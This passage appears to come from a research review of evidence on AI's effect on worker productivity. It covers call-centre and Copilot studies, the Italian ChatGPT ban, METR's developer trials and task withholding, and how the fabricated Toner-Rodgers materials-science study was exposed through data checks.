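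Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. The estimate was 24% when they adjusted only for the month and the agent's location, and it fell to 15% once they also adjusted for each agent's usual performance and months of experience. The figure leaves out many agents because the subcontractors who employed them did not consistently record whether issues were resolved.

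The average hides how much the effect varied with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Among the most skilled, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents or led them to take the quickest option. Across all agents, neither measure of quality changed much.

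### What difference-in-differences assumes

Researchers can't fully test the assumption that both groups would have improved at the same pace without AI, but they can check whether the groups did so before AI was introduced. In an event study, they estimate the difference between the groups for each month before and after the start date. The estimates should stay near zero before that date and, if AI has an effect, move away from zero afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output rose in the first month with the assistant, rose slightly more in the second and then held steady. Slowly diverging trends would be unlikely to produce a jump in the same month each agent got the tool.

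Weak performers can also recover from a bad spell without help, which might explain why they appeared to gain most. If so, the strongest agents should have declined at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted output separately for low-, middle- and high-skill agents and found no strong sign of this.

The timing of the rollout must also be unrelated to how the agents' performance was about to change. The company went slowly because only two people ran the training sessions, the budget limited the number of licences, and managers avoided sending a whole team for training at once. But managers chose who went first, and they might have favoured agents who were about to improve.

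Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this by using the date when the first person in each agent's team got access, instead of the agent's own date. A manager who picks favourites within a team has much less influence over that date. The estimated gain was then 0.55 issues an hour (about 28%), up from 0.30. Favouritism within teams therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, but the estimate almost doubled, which shows how much it depends on the method.

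The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The results for the 22 agents who had the assistant were similar to those of the main study. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 with other agents and lost most of the benefit of randomisation.

Finally, the estimate assumes that one agent's AI doesn't affect the agents still waiting for it. Economists call such an effect a spillover. The agents worked individually, and the system sent each chat to whoever was available. Even so, waiting agents may have picked up better answers from colleagues or managers, which would make the estimate too low. Faster agents may also have taken more chats, leaving fewer for the others, which would make it too high.

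Chat length is less affected by the queueing problem. It fell by 3.7 minutes from an average of 43, which would let an agent who handles one chat at a time complete about 9% more chats per hour. The rest of the rise in output came mostly from agents handling more chats at once.

A staggered rollout can also bias the estimate. A simple analysis compares some agents who get AI later with agents who already have it. If the early group is still improving because of AI, the later group's gain looks too small. Newer methods compare agents who have AI only with those who don't yet have it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these methods, they found a larger effect in most cases.

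Cui and colleagues' data offer a rare chance to check a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares developers who took up Copilot with those who had not, against a randomised one. At Microsoft, difference-in-differences gives a gain of 8% and the randomised estimate is 27%. At Accenture, the figures are 53% and 18%. The randomised estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain both gaps. But difference-in-differences may also understate the gain at some companies and overstate it at others, in which case no standard correction would fix the errors.

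### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A study of a government ban is less likely to be skewed by managers choosing the best moment to introduce AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Several teams have compared Italians' work with that of people in countries where ChatGPT stayed available.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. That figure counts only releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to install. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release on only 2.4% of days, and three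 broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered over 36,000 developers, used different outcomes, and found no clear change in output overall. Among less experienced developers, the amount and quality of output rose when ChatGPT became unavailable. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's errors had been slowing these developers down. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 developers and found the opposite, with the largest losses among novices.

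| Study | Period | Compared with | Measure | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two working days before and two after | Austria, France | Whether a developer published a release that day | About 50% fall |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four working days before and four after | Austria, France, Spain | Whether a developer produced anything that day | No clear change overall; about 8% rise for the less experienced |
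| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | France, Portugal | Number of code contributions per week | 6.4% fall overall; 15.2% fall for novices |

Bonabi and colleagues estimated that the largest weekly fall, of 8%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. This doesn't support Bonabi and colleagues' argument that the results conflict because a few days are too short to show the effect on software projects.

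The studies also measure productivity differently. A developer who saves three changes in a day instead of four counts as less productive in one study and equally productive in the other. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they use counts, so the conflict remains unexplained. The ban is therefore weak evidence about whether ChatGPT helped or hindered inexperienced programmers.

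Another weakness of the 6.4% fall is that Italian output was already drifting down before the ban. Over the preceding weeks, it went from about 6% above its level in the last week before the ban to about 1% below it, a drop as large as the effect Bonabi and colleagues attribute to the ban. Their study passes the usual test for similar trends because none of its estimates for those weeks differs significantly from zero. But each weekly estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can easily miss a drift of this size.

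Kreitmeir and Raschky used a different check, a placebo test. They repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter 2022. A sound method should find no effect when nothing happened, and most of their placebo estimates were small and not significant.

Some Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. Google searches for services that disguise a user's location jumped, and GitHub Copilot still worked. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The estimates also cover every Italian developer in the data, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so any effect on its users would have been larger.

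The evidence on financial analysts is more persuasive. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company should have affected both groups. During the ban the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. GitHub's records don't show who had used ChatGPT, so they can't provide the same check.

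### When a count of work becomes a target

Several of these studies count pull requests or similar activity. Cui and colleagues argue that the count is a reasonable measure of work because the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. This becomes doubtful when employees know their company is judging them by the count, because they may raise it without doing more useful work, a risk often called Goodhart's law.

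*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where this could easily have happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Most used Claude Code by the end, so the study covers much newer tools than the others. Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

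It is less clear how much of this increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use explained a rise of about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike. It could reflect AI that affected everyone, such as automatic code review, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level.

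Even the lower figure depends on the method. Estimates of the average gain after a developer started using AI range from 14% to 42%, and the two lowest, 14% and 18%, are not significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the methods behind those two understate a gain that grows with use. But only 36 developers worked without AI after the last of the new models arrived, which left few to compare with. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry.

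Several checks make it unlikely that developers simply inflated the number of pull requests. The easiest way to do so would be to split work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Pressure from the target should have raised the numbers soon after the announcement, but little changed until each developer began to use AI. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance.

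These results are weaker evidence that the extra work was useful. Code size was a good check when people wrote every line by hand, but AI makes long code almost as easy to produce as short code. Comparing developers also removes only the inflation that was equal across all of them. If AI made it easier to produce pull requests of little value, the method would count those as part of AI's effect. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes rose 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

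A target is less of a problem when the records also measure quality. The call-centre agents earned bonuses for resolving more issues quickly, but they had the same incentives before AI arrived, and customers' ratings gave a separate check on quality. At the software company, the nearest equivalent to those ratings was the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change, which fell slightly.

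But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the code, and people were checking less of it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Counting reverts also misses code that works but is hard to maintain. The steady share of reverts is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

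Once pull requests are a target, a doubling shows only that developers are submitting twice as many changes, which may not be worth twice as much to the company. The count also leaves out the cost of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7, so spending on the tool per pull request rose about twelvefold. Whether users benefit depends on what happens after the code is merged, which researchers can begin to trace through software releases and downloads.

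## What happens when workers refuse to work without AI

A field experiment on AI's effects needs some work done without AI, and people who rely on the tools may not agree to do it. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began that August, programmers seem to have saved time with AI, but so many avoided working without it that METR considers its own data unreliable.

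### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

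Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

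METR fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so developers couldn't look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they can when researchers count pull requests.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but by chance the tasks that allowed AI were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

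log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast)

Here "AI" equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and "forecast" is how long the developer predicted the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^*b* − 1. The estimate of *b* was 0.172, so tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

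### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

Three of the five factors concern the setting. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and old, and much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar, although METR collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Finally, developers were free to work without AI, so their overconfidence in it may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

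One participant, Domenic, wrote about doing 19 of the tasks on jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. The AI agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions when it wrote tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. It also tried to write features from its outdated memory of web standards instead of reading the current text. These faults would matter less in a new project with no conventions to follow.

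The trial is therefore evidence about experts working on mature code they know well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Objections to the slowdown

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the interval Lijo recalculated just includes zero. But even that interval excludes anything close to the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

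Some critics attribute the slowdown to inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice appeared to take about 25% less time with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the estimated effect for developers with over 50 hours of practice to roughly zero. Because this estimate depends on one developer's recollection, it can't settle whether practice helps.

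Domenic, who had little experience with agents before the trial, also doubts that inexperience was a major cause, because Cursor's agent was easy to learn. But Domenic thinks that customising agents, which was not worth the trouble for nine tasks, might be worthwhile for people who used them in their daily jobs.

The recordings support the times developers reported. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. Developers broke the rules in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks that were meant to be done without AI.

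Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI, which is harder to rule out. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, the 19% figure overstates the loss of productivity, but the code may just have been wordier. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others, whereas we would expect a larger one if extra work explained the slowdown.

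### The gap between believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

Domenic's account suggests how people can make this mistake. Getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game and was more engaging than writing similar code by hand, but it involved many false starts, whereas without AI Domenic just wrote the code. Some other developers found work with AI less tiring, and 69% of the participants kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been willing to work somewhat more slowly if the work was easier, which would make their choice reasonable even if they misjudged the time.

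The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI. They were no slower with AI on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. So if people withhold from a study the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, they will tend to withhold the tasks on which it does help most.

The size of the misjudgement probably varies. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, and programmers in the earlier Copilot experiment underestimated their gain. So researchers can't correct workers' survey estimates of the time AI saves them by simply subtracting 40 points.

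### The second trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025, with the same basic design and newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had not produced a reliable measure of AI's effect.

METR (2026) had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. During 2025, many open-source developers started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

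| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| 95% interval | 2% more to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |
| Equivalent change in output per hour | 16% less | 22% more | 4% more |

METR reported the result for returning developers as a speedup of "-18%", and this notation has helped to confuse readers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate as essentially unchanged from the first trial, although it had changed direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises the opposite error of presenting the result as a proven 18% boost.

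The change from 19% more time to 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The comparison is inexact because the first figure also includes six developers who didn't return.

New recruits had smaller and newer projects, so they should have gained more if large, familiar projects made AI unhelpful in the first trial. Their figure was smaller, but the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. Missing tasks may also have hidden some of the gain.

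### Missing developers and missing tasks

After the first trial, one participant told METR they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. This objection had become common by the second trial, when a growing share of developers said they would not accept this condition, even for pay and on tasks they chose. The second trial therefore lacked many of the developers who expected AI to help them most.

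Developers who did take part could still avoid working without AI by keeping some tasks out of the trial. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had done this. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A hypothetical example shows how this shrinks the measured saving. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four.

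| Invented example | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tasks | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |
| Four tasks that suit AI | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| All ten tasks | 20 | 12.8 | 36% |

A large enough trial of such developers would find a saving of 36% if they all submit all ten tasks, 10% if they all withhold the four that suit AI, and 29% if 40% of them withhold those four and the rest submit everything. A larger sample doesn't help, because the withheld tasks are never randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

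METR's real data fit this pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a speedup of 6% across all submitted tasks, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. The tasks that developers withheld probably had even larger savings.

METR knows what share of developers withheld tasks but not how many hours those tasks would have taken, so nobody can calculate the right correction. Suppose AI saved 6% of the time on submitted tasks and 60% on withheld ones. If the withheld tasks would have made up a fifth of all hours without AI, the true saving would be about 17%.

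METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working slowly less worthwhile. A developer who had to spend 20 hours on a task instead of two would earn $900 for the extra 18 hours, down from $2,700. METR believes people were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

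When workers withhold tasks, the trial becomes unrepresentative, but the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit. Problems that arise after random assignment are worse in one respect, because they can make the two groups of tasks differ.

METR found that some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI. One finished none of these tasks. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they finish are easier than the tasks done with AI, and AI looks less useful than it is. Adjusting for developers' forecasts corrects only for difficulty they foresaw. This was a minor problem in the first trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

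Timing work done with agents is a separate problem, and the recorded time can be too high or too low. Suppose a developer gives two agents one task each, and both finish after an hour. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the record shows two hours of work when only one has passed. If the developer reports only the minutes spent giving instructions and checking results, the record may leave out the time lost switching between tasks. METR's records probably contain both errors.

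These errors could be large for the heaviest users of agents. When METR examined how seven of its own staff used Claude Code, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of more than two main agents at once. A trial that times tasks one by one can miss much of this gain.

METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on AI's effect. That is reasonable for time saved, since the data leave out AI enthusiasts and tasks that developers withheld or abandoned, and these omissions all tend to push the estimate down. It's less certain that the estimates are a lower bound for the value of the work, because some developers chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, and some produced code of different quality or wrote more tests and documentation when they used AI.

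### METR's alternative designs

METR listed six other ways to measure AI's effect and has since published results from several of them.

Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay would keep the advantages of real work and could reduce both refusals and unfinished tasks, but they would be expensive. At $150 an hour, the roughly 490 hours of work in the first trial cost about $74,000. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% effect takes about 1,350 tasks, which would cost about $400,000 at the same pay and task length. As AI improves, working without it becomes slower by comparison, and the pay needed to persuade people to do so will probably rise. A short trial also can't show how people change their work over months.

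METR could instead randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then not have to guess which tasks might lose access to AI, but more of them would refuse to join, because they would risk losing it for the whole trial. The estimates would also be less precise, because developers differ greatly in speed and comparing different people doesn't cancel out those differences as comparing each person's own tasks does. This design worked for the Copilot trials of 2022 and 2023, when few programmers depended on AI, but it looks like the weakest option for studying heavy users now.

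When researchers set the task, participants can't withhold the work that suits AI. But experiments on set tasks are less realistic, and people may still refuse to do the task without AI.

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids such refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours, or 45% less time, to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours.

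This is the most promising design for studying people who won't work without AI. It compares the time needed to reach the same result, so quality is equal by the chosen measure, and counting only active work avoids some of the confusion over agents that run unattended. But it measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, not the gain from using AI instead of working unaided. The study also tested only one task, whose result a computer can measure easily. Applying the 1.8 figure to programming in general would be a mistake, as it was to treat the early Copilot exercise as typical.

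Observational data, such as records of what people ask agents to do, are easy to collect and don't require anyone to give up AI. But it is hard to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. For its seven staff, METR had a language model make these estimates and checked them against 34 human estimates. The model was usually within a factor of two or three, and most of its errors were overestimates. For one person whose work METR checked, tasks they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to pull requests and likewise warns that it overstates the productivity gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead compares firms that adopted AI at different times, which avoids these estimates but depends on the assumptions of difference-in-differences.

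Estimating productivity from the amount of code written also requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI speeds up nothing else. Under a simple model, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But in METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer by a factor near the middle of that range, and AI helps less with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is reasonable, but others at METR disagree.

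Questionnaires usefully supplement trials because they can include people who refuse to join them, but respondents may be wrong about how AI affects their work. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent recalled that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants and used different measures, so both could be right. METR could check the public work of two people who reported exceptionally large gains and was confident that both had overstated them.

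The remaining option is to test what AI agents can do alone. These tests need no human control group, but they don't measure people's productivity. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents could often write the core code for tasks from the first trial's projects, although the agents left out tests and documentation or broke style rules. Developers on those projects were still slower with AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

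METR also combined several kinds of evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up the development of new models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

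This pace depends on computing power and on how many people do the work, so it doesn't measure output per hour. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

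## How to check that the data are real

The methods above work only if the records are genuine. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a celebrated study of AI in the workplace because the university had no confidence in the data. The study reported a large sample and random assignment, so a reader who checked only those would have found few problems.

### The study and its reception

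*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an AI tool for scientists who develop new materials at a large, unnamed American company. Scientists entered the properties they wanted, and the tool suggested chemical structures that might have them. According to the paper, the company randomly assigned 221 teams, with 1,018 scientists in total, to receive the tool in one of three waves, about six months apart, starting in May 2022.

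The reported gains were large. Scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, 82% of the scientists said they had become less satisfied with their work.

The paper's only author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, was a second-year doctoral student at MIT. The paper began to circulate in November 2024, and two of MIT's best-known economists praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, whose growth forecast appeared earlier, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Toner-Rodgers presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar and submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal.

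### What MIT and reporters established

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the doubts began. On 5 January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. The two professors investigated and took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

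MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record*, a statement of 16 May 2025, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper's author was no longer at the university. It did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. It has never said publicly whether someone invented the data, altered them or obtained them improperly.

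Corning and 3M, two American companies with large materials laboratories, told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. On 31 January 2025, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. According to the agency's written decision, Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded to the complaint, and Corning won control of the address. Before then, its owner could have created email accounts that seemed to belong to Corning, but Dugan and Lahart don't report that anyone did.

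Toner-Rodgers gave other students a different account, saying that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study, which is a reasonable inference. The denials from Corning and 3M make his account harder to believe, but they don't rule out that the data came from another company.

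### Questions to ask about the source of the data

On the day of MIT's statement, Ben Shindel, a blogger with a background in materials science, published *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* in The BS Detector. It lists the warning signs that readers of the study had missed, and readers can use the list to check other studies.

The most useful check is whether anyone besides the author can confirm where the data came from. Shindel found it odd that a company would run a huge randomised trial on its own staff and hand the results to a single student. Anonymity alone is weak evidence that data are fake, because companies often insist on it, and the company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' call-centre study is also unnamed. But an adviser or journal editor can learn the company's name in confidence and contact it. They should find the contact details themselves, since an author could supply a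 false address or a forged letter.

A reader can also ask whether such a workplace exists. The 1,018 scientists were only those who mainly worked on discovering materials. Toner-Rodgers left out managers, technicians, new hires and anyone who had changed teams or left, so the whole laboratory would have been larger. About 32% of the scientists worked on metals, 25% on biomaterials, 24% on polymers and 19% on ceramics and glasses. Shindel could think of only four companies that might fit (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none fitted well. Patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, so there should also be evidence of the claimed results outside the company.

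It is harder to judge whether the author could have made the measurements. Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared the atomic structures of new crystals with those of more than 150,000 known materials, analysed the text of patents, and used a language model to sort 1.6 million entries in scientists' work logs. Shindel doubted that an economics student could easily do the crystal comparison, especially as the paper gave few details. But judging authors by their seniority would be unfair and unreliable. Noy and Zhang were also doctoral students at MIT when they ran their ChatGPT experiment. A better test is whether the paper explains each measurement well enough for a specialist to repeat it.

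Results can also be suspiciously tidy. In this paper the number, quality and novelty of the materials all rose, and the scientists' survey answers fitted the explanation for who gained most. Even a round of layoffs supported the argument, because the company mostly dismissed scientists who were bad at judging the tool's suggestions. Real workplaces are messier, as Accenture's abandoned Copilot experiment showed. But honest data can also produce tidy results if researchers leave out the outcomes that didn't work, so tidiness is a reason to ask questions and not a sign of fraud in itself.

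The last step is to check whether a specialist in the field being studied has read the paper. Early admirers of the Toner-Rodgers paper were mostly economists, who were well placed to judge the statistics but not the chemistry. Shindel points out that Toner-Rodgers reduced the quality of very different materials to a single score, although companies often care most about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to score. Shindel also reports that Robert Palgrave, a critic of earlier claims about AI and materials, was sceptical when the paper first appeared, partly because novelty is hard to define.

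Some of these doubts take little expertise to raise. Toner-Rodgers reported that 64% of the new materials were crystals, whose atoms are arranged in an orderly way. About half of the scientists worked on polymers and biomaterials, which often lack that order, and the biomaterials group discovered new materials at the highest rate. The 64% figure is still possible, but a chemist could have asked why so many of the materials were crystals.

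### What readers could have seen at the time

The case against the study looks more obvious now than it did in 2024, because the evidence that did most to discredit it came later or was not public. Shindel admits to skipping the paper when the press covered it, because the finding that AI made researchers more productive seemed unsurprising.

| Warning sign | Who could see it, and when | Possible innocent explanation |
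|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company and no outside confirmation | Any reader, from the start | The company insisted on secrecy |
| Very large laboratory with an unusual mix of work | Readers who knew the industry, from the start | The reader had overlooked a company |
| One junior author and many specialised measurements | Any reader, from the start | Unusual ability, or help from others |
| Clear results on almost everything | Any reader, from the start | A large effect, or selective reporting |
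| Figures in the tables that conflict | Anyone who recalculated them, from the start | Careless copying |
| 421 teams in the April 2024 draft, 221 in September | Only people who had both drafts | A change in which teams counted |
| Corning's complaint about the web address | Readers after January 2025 | Toner-Rodgers offered none to the agency |
| Denials by Corning and 3M | Readers of the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025 | The data came from another company |

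Together, the signs that were public from the start justified asking the author's advisers whether anyone had spoken to the company, though none of them could have proved that the data were false. The change between drafts was also worth asking about, because the share of idea generation done by AI also fell, from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Autor would not say whether he had seen the April draft, but he told Dugan and Lahart that "these are legitimate questions".

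### Recalculating the published tables

Readers without the raw data can still check whether a paper's numbers agree with one another. For a given sample size, the average of whole numbers can take only certain values, so some reported averages are impossible. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers turned this into a test called GRIM. Michèle Nuijten's program statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper.

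Toner-Rodgers reported 195 scientists in 41 teams in the third wave, with an average team size of 4.78. But 195 divided by 41 is 4.76, and it would take 196 scientists to give 4.78. In the first wave, the reported average fits 403 scientists, not the 404 in the text. Counting one scientist in the wrong wave would explain both errors, so this is probably a slip. Checking averages this way works best on small groups, because with 1,018 people, any average rounded to two decimal places is possible.

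The asterisks that mark statistical significance are also easy to check. One estimate of the effect on new materials is 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives 1.86, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The table marks this estimate as significant at the 1% level, which would require a ratio of about 2.6. The table also marks an estimate for prototypes as significant at the 5% level, but that estimate is 0.024 with a standard error of 0.015, which gives a p-value of about 0.11.

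The evidence for random assignment contains a more serious error. Metals specialists made up 34% of the first two waves but 20% of the third. The paper divides the difference between two groups by the typical standard deviation within them. For a share *p*, the standard deviation among individuals is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.47 for the first two waves and 0.40 for the third. The gap of 0.14 is therefore about 0.32 standard deviations. Toner-Rodgers reported 0.04, which made the groups look much better matched than they were.

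Two tables also give inconsistent figures for the scientists' age and time at the company. In the main table, their average age is 45.8 and their average time at the company is 7.1 years. An appendix table gives separate averages for the 447 who answered the survey and the 571 who didn't, which combine to an average age of 44.7 and 9.6 years at the company. The survey came late in the study, but that can't explain the mismatch, because the passage of time raises the same people's age and time at the company equally. Here the average age is 1.1 years lower in the appendix, while the average time at the company is 2.5 years higher.

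Duplicated numbers are another sign of trouble. Two tables based on different statistical methods show the same standard errors for materials, patents and prototypes (0.092, 0.022 and 0.010). The estimates beside them differ greatly, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone may have copied an old table and forgotten to update a row.

A reader who knew how staggered rollouts work could have asked what the control group was for the headline estimates. Those estimates cover the last five months of the data, up to June 2024. By then, even the third wave had had the tool for most of a year, so no scientists in the sample were still working without it.

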